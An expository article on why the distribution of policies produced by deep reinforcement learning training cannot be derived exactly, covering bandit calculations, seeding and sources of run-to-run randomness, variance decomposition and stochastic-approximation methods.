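# Analysing trained deep reinforcement learning policies when their exact distribution is intractable

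## What is being analysed, and which claims can be made about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to make a series of decisions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) lists board games, video games and autonomous vehicles among the field's applications. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the program has learned. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the program observes to an action or to probabilities of actions.

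Training twice with the same settings can produce two policies that behave differently. A training procedure therefore defines a probability distribution over policies, and for realistic procedures nobody can write that distribution down. However, many useful claims about trained policies depend on only one feature of the distribution, and some do not depend on it at all.

### Agents, returns and weights

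The program that acts is the agent, and whatever it acts on, such as a maze or a video game, is the environment. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a number, the reward. An episode runs from a starting state to an end point, and the sequence of observations and actions in it is a trajectory. The return is the total reward of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

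R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is a discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.84 after 17 steps of discounting and 0.13 after 200, so an agent that reaches its goal sooner earns a higher return.

Most methods also keep value estimates, which are forecasts of the return. The value of an action in a given state is the expected return if the agent takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. An agent with accurate estimates could act greedily, always taking the action with the highest estimated value. Early in training the estimates are poor, and a purely greedy agent may never try actions whose value it underestimates, so the agent has to explore. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise acts greedily.

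DQN (deep Q-network) is one of two methods that recur in this literature. It trains a network that maps an observation to one value estimate per action. The agent acts ε-greedily and stores every step in a memory, from which the algorithm draws random batches. For each step in a batch, the algorithm computes a target equal to the reward received plus the discounted value estimate of the best next action. If the reward was 1, the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the best next action has an estimate of 10, the target is 10.9. If the current estimate is 9, the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise it slightly. The estimates used in the targets come from a copy of the network that changes more slowly. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents the memory and the slow copy as two ways of stabilising training.

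PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a network that outputs action probabilities directly, alongside a critic that estimates values. The agent collects a batch of experience with its current policy. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions more probable if they led to better results than the critic predicted, and less probable if they led to worse ones. A clipping rule discourages large changes in a single update. The agent then collects a new batch with the updated policy.

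In both methods, the current weights influence which experience the agent gathers next, and that experience changes the weights, so a lucky discovery in the first few minutes of training can alter everything the agent sees afterwards.

### From a setting to a distribution over policies

The training pipeline is everything that turns a setting into a trained policy: the algorithm, network, environment, code, hardware and stopping rule. The setting, written θ, is the input that the analyst varies, usually the reward function. A training run is one execution of the pipeline from start to finish. Patterson and colleagues compare a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies of laboratory rat, and each agent it produces to an individual animal. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) express the same idea in notation by treating the policy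 from one run as a random draw from the algorithm.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, add the setting. In their account the training process takes in θ and puts out a probability distribution over policies, the policy distribution. To get from there to behaviour, draw a policy from the distribution, place it in the starting state, let it act, and ask whether the resulting trajectory belongs to some set X that the analyst cares about. One of their examples for X comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game: all the trajectories in which the agent has left the first room by step 1,000. The probability of X is a mixture,

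p(X | θ) = Σ Pr(π | θ) · Pr(trajectory in X | π)

with the sum running over all policies π that the pipeline can produce. (Where the weights vary continuously, an integral takes the place of the sum.)

The mixture combines three kinds of chance. Chance in training determines which policy results. The policy's actions add a second kind when the agent samples them from probabilities the policy outputs. The environment adds the third, for example through sensor noise or random starting positions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the probability of a trajectory under a fixed policy as the product, over all steps, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the next observation. Training affects this product only through the choice of policy. Sampled actions and environment noise also occur during training, but their effects end up in the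 weights, so the analyst counts them as chance in training.

Not every kind of uncertainty need be present. A greedy DQN policy in a deterministic game plays every episode identically, so the only uncertainty is about which policy the training run produced. By contrast, *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) studies how the same policy earns different returns from one episode to the next in noisy environments. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses separate measures for variability across training runs and variability across episodes of one fixed policy.

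The same value of p(X | θ) can describe different sets of policies. If it is 0.3, every policy from the pipeline might do X in 30% of its episodes, or three policies in ten might always do X and the other seven never. If a company trains one policy and installs it in a thousand machines, the first case means that X happens in about 30% of episodes across the machines, and the second means a 30% risk that all thousand machines always do X.

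Suppose half the training runs yield a policy that succeeds in 90% of episodes and the other half yield one that succeeds in 10%. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the score from a random episode of a random policy has variance 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from chance within episodes and 0.16 from differences between the policies. Running one policy for ten thousand more episodes would estimate its success rate very precisely but give no information about the variance between policies.

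### A case with an exact answer

For a small enough task, the policy distribution can be calculated with simple arithmetic. In a bandit problem, the agent pulls one of several levers, called arms, in each trial. In this example there are two arms, where arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and arm 2 always gives a reward of 1. The agent keeps a value estimate for each arm, starting at 0. With probability ε it picks one of the two arms uniformly at random; otherwise it pulls the arm with the higher estimate, or arm 1 if they are tied. The learning rate is 1, so a single pull sets an arm's estimate to its true reward. After T trials exploration stops, and the finished policy pulls whichever arm has the higher estimate, with the same tie rule.

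On the first trial the estimates tie, so the greedy choice is arm 1. Pulling it lifts its estimate to 0.5, above the 0 of arm 2, and it remains the greedy choice. Only a random pick can bring the agent to arm 2, and on each trial this happens with probability ε/2. The first such pull sets the estimate for arm 2 to 1, and from then on arm 2 is the greedy choice for good. The finished policy pulls the worse arm only if all T trials missed arm 2:

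Pr(finished policy pulls arm 1) = (1 − ε/2)^T

For ε = 0.1 and T = 20 this is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The policy distribution therefore assigns probability 0.36 to the policy that pulls arm 1 and 0.64 to the policy that pulls arm 2. With 100 trials, the probability of the arm 1 policy drops to 0.006.

The setting θ here is the pair of payoffs (0.5, 1). Swapping them, so that arm 1 pays 1 and arm 2 pays 0.5, makes the same pipeline yield a different distribution. The agent then finishes on the worse arm only if the first trial was a random pick of arm 2 and the next 19 all missed arm 1, which has probability 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, about 0.02. The tie-breaking rule helps the agent when arm 1 pays more and hurts it otherwise. Even so, swapping the payoffs changes which arm the agent is more likely to finish on after 20 trials, which is a small instance of retargetability.

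The trained policy is greedy and the payoffs are fixed, so training is the only source of randomness so far. If the agent kept exploring after training with ε = 0.1, its choice of actions would also be random, and the probability of pulling arm 1 on a given trial would be 0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 0.05, or about 0.37.

Turner and Tadepalli analyse a similar but larger bandit problem, with five arms and 100 trials. They do not fix the initial estimates, and they treat exploration as a choice among the four arms other than the current favourite. They show that the policy ends on the best arm with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T, which is 0.92 at ε = 0.1. Even for a bandit, this slightly more general setting yields a lower bound instead of an exact probability. For reinforcement learning proper, they abandon the explicit function and say that one cannot define and evaluate the probabilities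 that such a training process produces.

### Four kinds of claim

A policy network may have millions of weights, and the full policy distribution would assign a probability to every configuration of them. Analysts seldom need the full distribution to answer their questions. The table lists four claims people want to make, the quantity each one depends on, and that quantity's value for the bandit with ε = 0.1 and T = 20.

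| Claim about | Quantity | In the two-armed case |
|---|---|---|
| This finished policy | Probability of X under the one policy in hand | 0 or 1; the two value estimates settle it |
| The next run | Share of the policy distribution that has a given property | 0.36 for ending on the worse arm |
| A comparison of two pipelines | Difference between two such numbers, or only its sign | 0.36 with ε = 0.1 against 0.12 with ε = 0.2 |
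| Most settings | Number of settings at which one outcome set is more probable than another | The better arm is the more probable one for every pair of unequal positive payoffs |

When the analysis concerns one finished policy, the weights are fixed, so it doesn't matter whether the training run was typical or what other policies the pipeline might have produced. The policy's results still depend on chance in its actions and in the environment. The analyst can measure both by running episodes, as long as those episodes resemble the ones the policy will meet in use. The usual mistake is to treat the result for one policy as a result for the training method. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, warns that a single unrepresentative run can lead people to reject an approach that does well on average or accept one that does not.

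Predicting the next training run does require knowing something about the policy distribution, but only the probability that a policy drawn from it has the property of interest, such as "falls over in more than 1% of episodes". Each training run is one independent draw. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times with identical configurations on a task of swinging up a pendulum, and about 30% of the runs failed. That 30% estimates the probability that another such run will fail. Neither the average return nor the margin of error around it estimates this probability. The margin of error shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, while the proportion of failures converges to the true probability of failure.

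An average may not describe any actual policy. In the bandit, the mean payoff over runs is 0.82, yet every finished policy earns either 0.5 or 1. Patterson and colleagues found something similar in 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, a standard test problem. The mean return was about −425, but the most likely return was about −450, and some agents reached −250. Hussing and colleagues point out that policies with similar returns can behave differently, so a claim about behaviour needs a property that refers to behaviour.

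Crediting a change in the reward function for a better policy requires comparing two pipelines, one with each reward function. The claim is about the difference between their policy distributions in some chosen respect, such as the mean return or the failure rate, and often the sign of the difference is enough. One policy from each pipeline is not enough to establish it unless the difference is large relative to the run-to-run variation. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs for each of two reward objectives. Under one objective alone, the score of interest ranged from −0.070 to +0.110, a wider spread than the gap between the objectives.

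*Most settings.* The last claim is about the map from θ to policies, and concerns how many settings make the outcomes in a set B more probable than those in a set A when the rest of the pipeline is held fixed. At each setting the analyst needs to know only which of two probabilities is larger, and sometimes one argument settles this for a whole family of settings. The bandit calculation is an example. It depends only on both payoffs being positive and on which is greater, so at 20 trials the better arm is the more probable outcome for infinitely many payoff pairs, not just 0.5 and 1. The claim does not cover how probable that arm is (0.64 in one order, 0.98 in the other). A majority of settings also may not include the one somebody actually trains on. Designers do not choose reward functions at random, so a result about most reward functions predicts what a particular agent will do only if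 there is some further reason to think its reward function is not an exception.

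## Listing and isolating the sources of randomness in training

Most of the randomness in a training run comes from pseudo-random number generators, which are deterministic programs that turn a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed produces the same sequence, so an analyst who controls every seed can replay the random choices exactly. Other differences between runs come from the timing and arithmetic of the hardware, which seeds don't control.

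### Where chance enters a run

Before the first episode, the program fills the network with small random weights. A seed fixes them completely. Researchers can check this by comparing a hash of the weights (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes) from two runs with the same seed, taken before the first update.

The environment is the next source of randomness. Atari games begin in the same state every time, so DQN pipelines often start each episode with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. Transitions can also be random. In the later version of the standard Atari test suite, the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25, regardless of the agent's new choice. A seed fixes both if the analyst passes it to the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a seeding function for Python, NumPy and PyTorch, but an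 environment with its own random number generator needs its own seed. The analyst can check the seeding by running the same recorded actions twice with the same seed and comparing every observation and reward.

Some simulators fail this check even with a fixed seed. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) tested the robotics simulator Gazebo in its usual arrangement, where the agent and simulator are separate programs that exchange messages. The delay between an observation and the resulting action varied by several physics steps, and the trajectories diverged across 100 trials from identical starting states. When the agent and simulator ran in a single process, the trajectories were effectively identical.

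Exploratory actions come from a random number generator as well, whether the agent acts ε-greedily or samples from the probabilities that a PPO network outputs. A seed fixes the random numbers, but the same random move made in two different states leads to different experience. If one generator is used for everything and an episode ends one step earlier in one run, the reset draws its number early and shifts every later draw. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave the idle opening steps, the exploratory actions and the minibatches a separate seeded generator each. For minibatches, which are random batches from DQN's memory, the seed fixes which positions the algorithm draws, but their contents depend on everything the agent did before. Logging actions and batch positions in two runs shows the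 first step at which they differ.

Many pipelines run several copies of the environment in parallel. If the program processes results in order of arrival, that order depends on how the operating system schedules the work, which a seed does not affect. Waiting for all the copies and processing their results in a fixed order solves this, but is somewhat slower. One can check whether the order repeats by logging the number of each copy as its results are processed.

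The last source is arithmetic. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits large sums among many parallel units and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. *Mojo* (2026) adds that GPU libraries select among several routines for the same operation while the program runs, depending on factors such as batch size and device state.

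Setting a seed does not remove this variation. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, note that users of cuDNN, the library underneath most deep learning software, can only switch it off, which slowed operations by about 15%. In one test, the variation changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. PyTorch has switches for deterministic operation, but according to the textbook's listing, they may not cover every operation. The listing sets them to print a warning when an operation has no deterministic version, but for an audit it is safer to let the program stop with an error. Determinism can be checked by computing one update twice from the same saved weights and batch, then comparing hashes of the results.

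Even a fully deterministic program can be relied on to repeat its results only on the same hardware and software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) summarises PyTorch's guidance as guaranteeing repeatable training on a given platform and release, but not an exact match across GPU designs or software versions. Nagarajan and colleagues ran their deterministic code on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and library versions. Repeated runs on each machine gave identical learning curves, but the curves differed between the machines.

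### Releasing one source at a time

Once a pipeline is deterministic, an analyst can let one source of randomness vary and measure how much the results spread. Nagarajan and colleagues did this with deep Q-learning on the Atari game Breakout, where the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball at rows of bricks. They first confirmed that repeated runs had identical weights at intervals throughout training. Then they trained six groups of five networks for 20 million time steps each. One group kept every source fixed, and each of the others let one vary. They evaluated each network on 100 greedy episodes under the same conditions as the rest of its group, so any difference in score within a group came from the policies. In every group except the one with random transitions, the episodes began from 100 prepared starting states.

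| Source released | Mean final score | Standard deviation over five runs | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Environment transitions | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |
| Minibatch sampling | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |

The runs in the GPU group started with the same weights and seeds. Their experience was identical for tens of thousands of steps, until rounding differences grew large enough to change an action. Different actions then produced different training data, and the final scores varied by 12%.

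The experiment shows that each source can produce a spread by itself, but it is much weaker evidence for ranking them. With five runs and normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value, which is roughly 28 to 136 for initial weights and 9 to 45 for GPU arithmetic. Nagarajan and colleagues found a difference between those two groups only at the 10% significance level, and none between initial weights and exploration. The order also changes with the measure. Minibatch sampling has the smallest spread when each run is scored by its final network, but the largest standard deviation (33.0) when each run is scored by its best network, because one network scored above 200. The environment row also differs from the others because random transitions make Breakout a different game, the evaluation used random transitions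 instead of the prepared starting states, and the exploration rate fell to 0.01 rather than 0.1.

Haridevan and colleagues ran a coarser test in 2026, using PPO on a simulated drone-hovering task. They trained five policies with the same seed and five with different seeds, each for 500,000 steps with eight parallel environments. The five same-seed runs had identical weight hashes at every checkpoint and all ended with a return of 18.43. The other five averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The environment's seed was fixed in both groups, so this spread doesn't include the effect of varying it. The matching hashes are more useful in practice because they show that a parallel robotics simulation can be deterministic, at least on fixed hardware.

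The same approach can show when runs diverge. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studies how language models trained with reinforcement learning report their own failures. The experiment restored a complete training state at step 150, including the state of the random number generators, kept the data order fixed and changed only the random choices in the text the model generated afterwards. Reporting behaviour could still diverge, so the initial weights and the randomness before step 150 had not determined it.

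### Why the contributions need not add up

Squaring the standard deviations in such a table does not generally give each source's share of the total variance. That calculation assumes that every source adds its own independent amount to the score, which is often untrue in neural network training because it amplifies small differences.

Summers and Dinneen measured the effect of each source on image classifiers, with 100 runs per source. Varying one source at a time while fixing the others gave standard deviations in accuracy of 0.23 percentage points for initial weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for random alterations to the images and 0.22 for nondeterminism in cuDNN. Varying all four together gave 0.26, but would have given 0.47 if the variances had added. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows produced roughly as much spread as any of the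 sources. When training is this unstable, any change to the weights produces nearly the full spread, so varying more sources adds little.

How much of the variance a single source of randomness can produce alone depends on the length of training. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, compared varying only the initial weights with varying every source, using 4,000 image-classification runs per condition. After 64 passes through the data, the standard deviations were 0.158 and 0.160 points, respectively. After four passes, they were 0.38 and 0.45. This difference may help explain why researchers disagree about whether it is worthwhile to fix only some sources. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that doing so can reduce variance. Zhuang and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026),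 found it ineffective to fix only one part of the system.

Sources can also interact, in which case the variance measured for one depends on the values at which the others are fixed. Suppose a run scores 1 if both its initial weights and its early exploration are favourable, and 0 otherwise, and each is independently favourable with probability ½. A quarter of runs succeed, so the variance is ¼ × ¾ = 0.1875. If the analyst varies one source at a time and the fixed one happens to be favourable, each source gives a variance of 0.25, and their sum of 0.5 is more than twice the true total. If the fixed one happens to be unfavourable, every run fails and neither source appears to have any effect.

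A crossed design avoids this by training with every combination of several values of each source. In the example, the average score is ½ for favourable weights and 0 for unfavourable ones, so the weights contribute a variance of 0.0625. Exploration contributes the same amount, and their interaction contributes the remaining 0.0625. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) varied a reward function written by a language model and the seed of the reinforcement learning run. With the reward function fixed, the seed's apparent share of the variance was 275.6% in one environment and 439.5% in another. Training with all 25 combinations of five reward functions and five seeds gave usable estimates, though with wide margins of error.

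Another way to measure a source's own share is to train pairs of runs that have that source in common and vary everything else independently. The correlation between the paired scores equals the share, which in the example is 0.0625 / 0.1875, or one third. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) used this method on continuous control tasks and found a very small correlation between runs with the same initial weights and starting experience. Nagarajan and colleagues had found a large spread when only the initial weights varied. The two results come from different algorithms and tasks, but they would be compatible even within one pipeline, because varying the weights alone may be enough to scatter the results even if fixing them barely reduces the spread while other sources still vary.

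### Chance and choice

Training with a new seed draws another policy from the same distribution, but changing the learning rate, library version or implementation of the algorithm changes the distribution, even if the algorithm's name stays the same.

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao et al., 2025) compared five widely used implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with matching hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) and five runs per game. Three implementations beat a professional human player's score in half of their runs, while the other two did so in fewer than 15%. The developers of Tianshou, one of the two weaker implementations, traced its result to a misleading code example. Anyone who had followed that example would have sampled policies from a much worse distribution and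 might have attributed the poor results to PPO itself.

The three strong implementations performed equally well on average but differed significantly in nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three would be significant by chance, so a few of the nine differences may not be real. The evidence was overwhelming in the game Atlantis, however, where the scores differed because one implementation by default allowed episodes longer than the 108,000 frames at which the other two stopped. With the same limit, its mean score fell from about 2.09 million to 848,000, close to the 881,000 and 946,000 of the others. This correction removed the significant differences in three of the nine games. Differences in how the implementations limited and averaged their weight updates did not matter.

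Hundal and colleagues also repeated three comparisons from a 2017 study of hyperparameters, using a different implementation of the same algorithm, DDPG. Two of the study's three recommendations did not hold, since a larger network no longer beat a smaller one and unscaled rewards no longer beat scaled ones. Five runs per option are too few to show that the options perform equally, but the original advice does not automatically carry over to another implementation.

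An analysis can include both random factors, such as seeds, and factors the experimenter chooses, such as configurations, if it labels them separately. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) divides the variance in performance among tasks, configurations, training seeds and evaluation episodes. The shares depend on which configurations the analyst includes. When the analysis kept only each method's best quarter of configurations, the configuration share shrank and the seed and episode shares grew. The percentage of variance attributed to seeds therefore means little without a list of the configurations included.

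### What to fix, vary and record

Repeating a run and measuring run-to-run variation require different arrangements.

| Item | To repeat one run | To measure the spread | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights, exploration, minibatches | Same seeds, separate generators | New seeds for every run | All seeds, hash of the initial weights |
| Environment | Same seed | New seeds, if the claim covers chance in the environment | Version, seeds, episode limit |
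| Parallel workers | Wait for all, process in fixed order | Same rule in every run | Number of workers, collection rule |
| GPU arithmetic | Deterministic operations on the same GPU model | Same mode in every run | GPU model, driver, library versions |
| Code, hyperparameters, stopping rule | Same | Same | Code version, full configuration with defaults |
| Evaluation episodes | Same starting states or seeds | Same set for every policy | Episode seeds, GPU model |

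Training should stop after a set number of steps or updates, because a time limit would stop it after fewer of them on a busy machine. The evaluation record should include the GPU, because a policy can choose different actions on different hardware when two actions are nearly tied. For this reason, *AgriManager* (2026), a benchmark for language models that manage farms, lists the GPU for every run it re-scored.

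Deterministic code is also useful for measuring the spread. If every run has its own recorded seeds, an analyst can replay a failed run to look for the cause. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same bank of 50 seeds for all its variants, with a separate random stream for the initial weights of its deep learning variants. Where determinism is too slow or impossible, varying the seeds may still capture most of the variation. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) found that seeds had a larger effect than hardware-level differences in every comparison it inspected.

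With a fixed seed, a deterministic pipeline produces the same policy from its distribution on every run. The standard deviation across these runs is zero, however much the results would vary across seeds, and the policy may not be typical. The fully deterministic Breakout runs all scored 146.7, but the groups of runs that let one source of randomness vary in the same version of the game averaged between 109 and 133. In the two-armed bandit with ε = 0.1 and 20 trials, a thousand runs from one seed would all end on the same arm, so they couldn't be used to estimate the probability of ending on the worse arm, which is 0.36.

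## Why the distribution cannot be derived, and what approximations recover

To find how probable a trained policy was, an analyst would have to follow every possible training run at once, rather than replay the one that produced it. The standard tool for this is the Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current state.

### Training as a Markov chain

The state of a DQN training run includes more than the network's weights. What DQN does next also depends on its memory of past steps, the slow copy of the network, the current position in the episode, and the optimiser, which turns errors into weight changes and often keeps running averages of earlier changes. If the exploration rate follows a schedule, the step count matters too. The same is true of Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, even in its much simpler form with value estimates stored in a table.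 Zhang and Xie (2024) point out in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* that these estimates are not a Markov chain by themselves, but become one when combined with the latest step of experience.

Let zₜ contain everything on that list after t steps. Then

zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, uₜ; θ)

where uₜ stands for the random draws at step t (exploratory actions, batch, environment noise, unpredictable rounding) and F is the training program, which also depends on the setting θ. The trained policy is the policy network in the final state. The policy distribution is the image of the random draws under this procedure, which means that the probability of any set of policies is the total probability of all the starting weights and draws that lead to it.

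Amortila, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, follow the distribution instead of a single run. If μ₀ is the distribution of starting states, and K gives the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state, the distribution after n steps is

μₙ = μ₀Kⁿ

The policy distribution is therefore perfectly well defined. The difficulty lies in carrying out the multiplication.

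Deriving the distribution was easy for the two-armed bandit. Twenty trials allow 2²⁰ sequences of pulls, about a million, but with payoffs of 0.5 and 1 the agent's future depends only on whether it has pulled arm 2 yet. Histories that agree on this can be merged, which leaves a chain with two states. The agent moves from "not yet" to "pulled" with probability 0.05 per trial and never moves back. For a deep network, two histories usually produce different weights, and different weights lead to different futures. The only summary known to be sufficient is z itself, which may contain millions of weights and a million stored steps.

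The distribution of a trained network's weights cannot be derived because the updates are nonlinear. Each update changes the shape of the distribution, so no short list of numbers can describe it. A large number of possible histories would not be enough to cause this problem. DQN can draw a single batch of 32 from a million stored steps in about 10¹⁵⁷ ways, but a thousand coin tosses have about 10³⁰¹ possible sequences, and the number of heads still follows a simple formula because the tosses are independent and their order doesn't matter. Order-dependence alone would not be enough either. If each update multiplied a single weight by a constant and added normally distributed noise, a weight that started with a normal distribution would keep one, and its mean and variance would summarise every history.

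### Feedback between the policy and its data

In reinforcement learning, an unlucky early update changes both the network's weights and the data it learns from, whereas in supervised learning it changes only the weights, because the network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples.

One way to see how much this matters is to remove it. Amortila and colleagues analyse methods, including tabular Q-learning, in which the sampled experience does not depend on the current estimates. They give two copies of the algorithm the same random draws but different starting estimates, and show that the expected distance between the copies shrinks with every update by a factor of at least

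1 − η + ηγ

where η is the learning rate and γ the discount factor. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the factor is 0.999, so after about 4,600 updates at most 1% of the initial distance remains. The distribution of estimates converges to a single limit, and the starting point no longer matters. Zhang and Xie prove a similar result for Q-learning on one continuous stream of experience, provided that the policy collecting it never changes. Q-learning contains a nonlinear step, taking the highest of several estimates, so nonlinearity by itself does not produce separate outcomes.

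With feedback restored, training runs that start from the same weights can end with different policies. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) ran a variant of DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions. The variant had only two weights, which could represent the optimal values exactly, and every run started from weights at which the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third ended up alternating between two suboptimal policies.

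Feedback alone was not enough to create the traps either. According to Gopalan and Thoppe, the traps disappear when the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every state and action. In their example, the estimates shared weights, so correcting one shifted the others. This could change the greedy action in another state, and therefore the data the algorithm collected. The value function was linear in the weights, and the nonlinearity came from the greedy choice, which switches abruptly when two estimates cross.

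### What "intractable" means here

A distribution may have no closed form, meaning that no formula gives its probabilities. This is often harmless. For example, the cumulative probabilities of the normal distribution have no elementary formula, but any spreadsheet can compute them.

Policy distributions are also infeasible to compute. A grid with ten values for each of only 100 weights has 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Enumerating the random draws would take too long. If training is deterministic given a 32-bit seed, running it with all of the roughly 4.3 billion seeds would give the exact distribution over policies for those seeds. At an hour per run, this would take 490,000 years of computing.

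The distribution can still be sampled, because every independent training run is an exact draw from it. The precision of an estimate based on these draws depends on the number of runs, not the number of weights. If 30% of policies have some property, an estimate of that share from 100 runs has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Approximations are attractive mainly when runs are expensive, or when the analyst wants to know why the outcomes vary and how they would change with, say, the learning rate.

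### Following the average update

When the learning rate is small, a single update barely moves the weights, and over many updates the noise partly cancels. Stochastic approximation, the theory of such noisy step-by-step procedures, uses this to replace training with a differential equation. Write the update as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηₜ g(wₜ, xₜ)

where w is the weights and x the sampled data. Averaging g over the data that arise at fixed weights w gives the mean drift ḡ(w), and the approximation is the solution of

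dw/dt = ḡ(w)

*The ODE Method for Asymptotic Statistics in Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the real updates are a noisy version of Euler's method, which solves a differential equation by taking short straight steps. The usual proofs require a drift that varies smoothly with the weights, bounded weights, and a learning rate that shrinks fast enough to average out the noise but slowly enough to keep training from stalling.

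The differential equation replaces the whole distribution with a single path, which is a good description only if nearly all runs stay close to it. In the bandit with ε = 0.1 and payoffs of 0.5 and 1, the equation's estimate for arm 2 follows 1 − e^(−0.05t) while arm 1 is the greedy choice, where t is the number of trials multiplied by the learning rate. The estimate passes 0.5, the value of arm 1, at t ≈ 13.9, so at t = 20 every run should favour arm 2. With a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,000 trials, more than 99.9% of runs do. In the original example, with a learning rate of 1 and 20 trials, t is also 20, but only 64% of runs end on arm 2.

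ε-greedy exploration also breaks the smoothness assumption. Gopalan and Thoppe illustrate the problem with a drift of −1 when w is above zero and +1 otherwise. An algorithm with shrinking steps converges to zero, yet the differential equation has no solution that starts there. They therefore use a differential inclusion, which allows a whole set of directions wherever the drift jumps. The analyst divides the space of weights into regions within which the greedy action in each state stays the same, finds the drift in each region, and allows every weighted average of the neighbouring drifts on the borders. The last step is to prove that the algorithm follows solutions of the inclusion.

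Gopalan and Thoppe do this for idealised versions of Q-learning and the closely related SARSA, with value functions that are linear in the weights. The result covers all long-run behaviour, including the oscillation between policies. If the drifts on both sides of a border point towards it, the weights slide along the border while the greedy policy keeps switching.

This analysis identifies where training can end up, but not how likely each endpoint is. If the updates are deterministic and only the starting weights are random, the probability of an endpoint is the probability of starting in its basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies these basins for learning agents in a game of cooperation and defection. Its model has eight value estimates, and the drift is linear except where two estimates for the same state are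 tied. Basins can be mapped in eight dimensions, but a network's weight space has far too many, and noise during training can carry a run from one basin into another.

### Adding the noise back

A diffusion model keeps the average drift and represents the noise as continuous random motion. Researchers have mostly used it to study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way of training neural networks. SGD uses a random batch of data to estimate how the loss, a measure of error, changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

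Take one weight w near a minimum of the loss at zero. The slope of the loss is hw, where h is the curvature, and each measurement of the slope has a random error σξ, with ξ drawn from the standard normal distribution. The update is

w ← w − η(hw + σξ)

If the variance of w is V before the update, it is (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ² afterwards. In the long run these two values are equal, so

V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

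The corresponding diffusion, dw = −hw dt + √η σ dB, where B is Brownian motion, has variance ησ²/(2h). For h = σ = 1, the two compare as follows.

| Learning rate η | Exact variance | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00503 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.0526 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | no stationary value | 1 |

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes the behaviour behind this calculation: SGD with a constant learning rate first moves towards a minimum and then bounces around it. With many weights, the curvature differs by direction. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that the variance settles only if η is below 2 divided by the largest curvature, and that the diffusion result holds when η times that curvature is small. At η = 0.03, the diffusion variance is 1.5%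 too low in a direction with curvature 1, but a quarter of the true value in a direction with curvature 50. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the exact distribution for quadratic losses, with and without momentum (a running average of past updates), and also finds much larger fluctuations than the continuous theory gives.

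Even the corrected formula has a more basic limitation because, like the original, it describes only the scatter around a single minimum. Suppose there are two minima, at −1 and +1, and half the runs end near each, with a variance of 0.05 around it. The variance over all runs is 1.05, so the local calculation accounts for less than 5% of it. The calculation also does not show whether the runs split half and half or 99 to 1.

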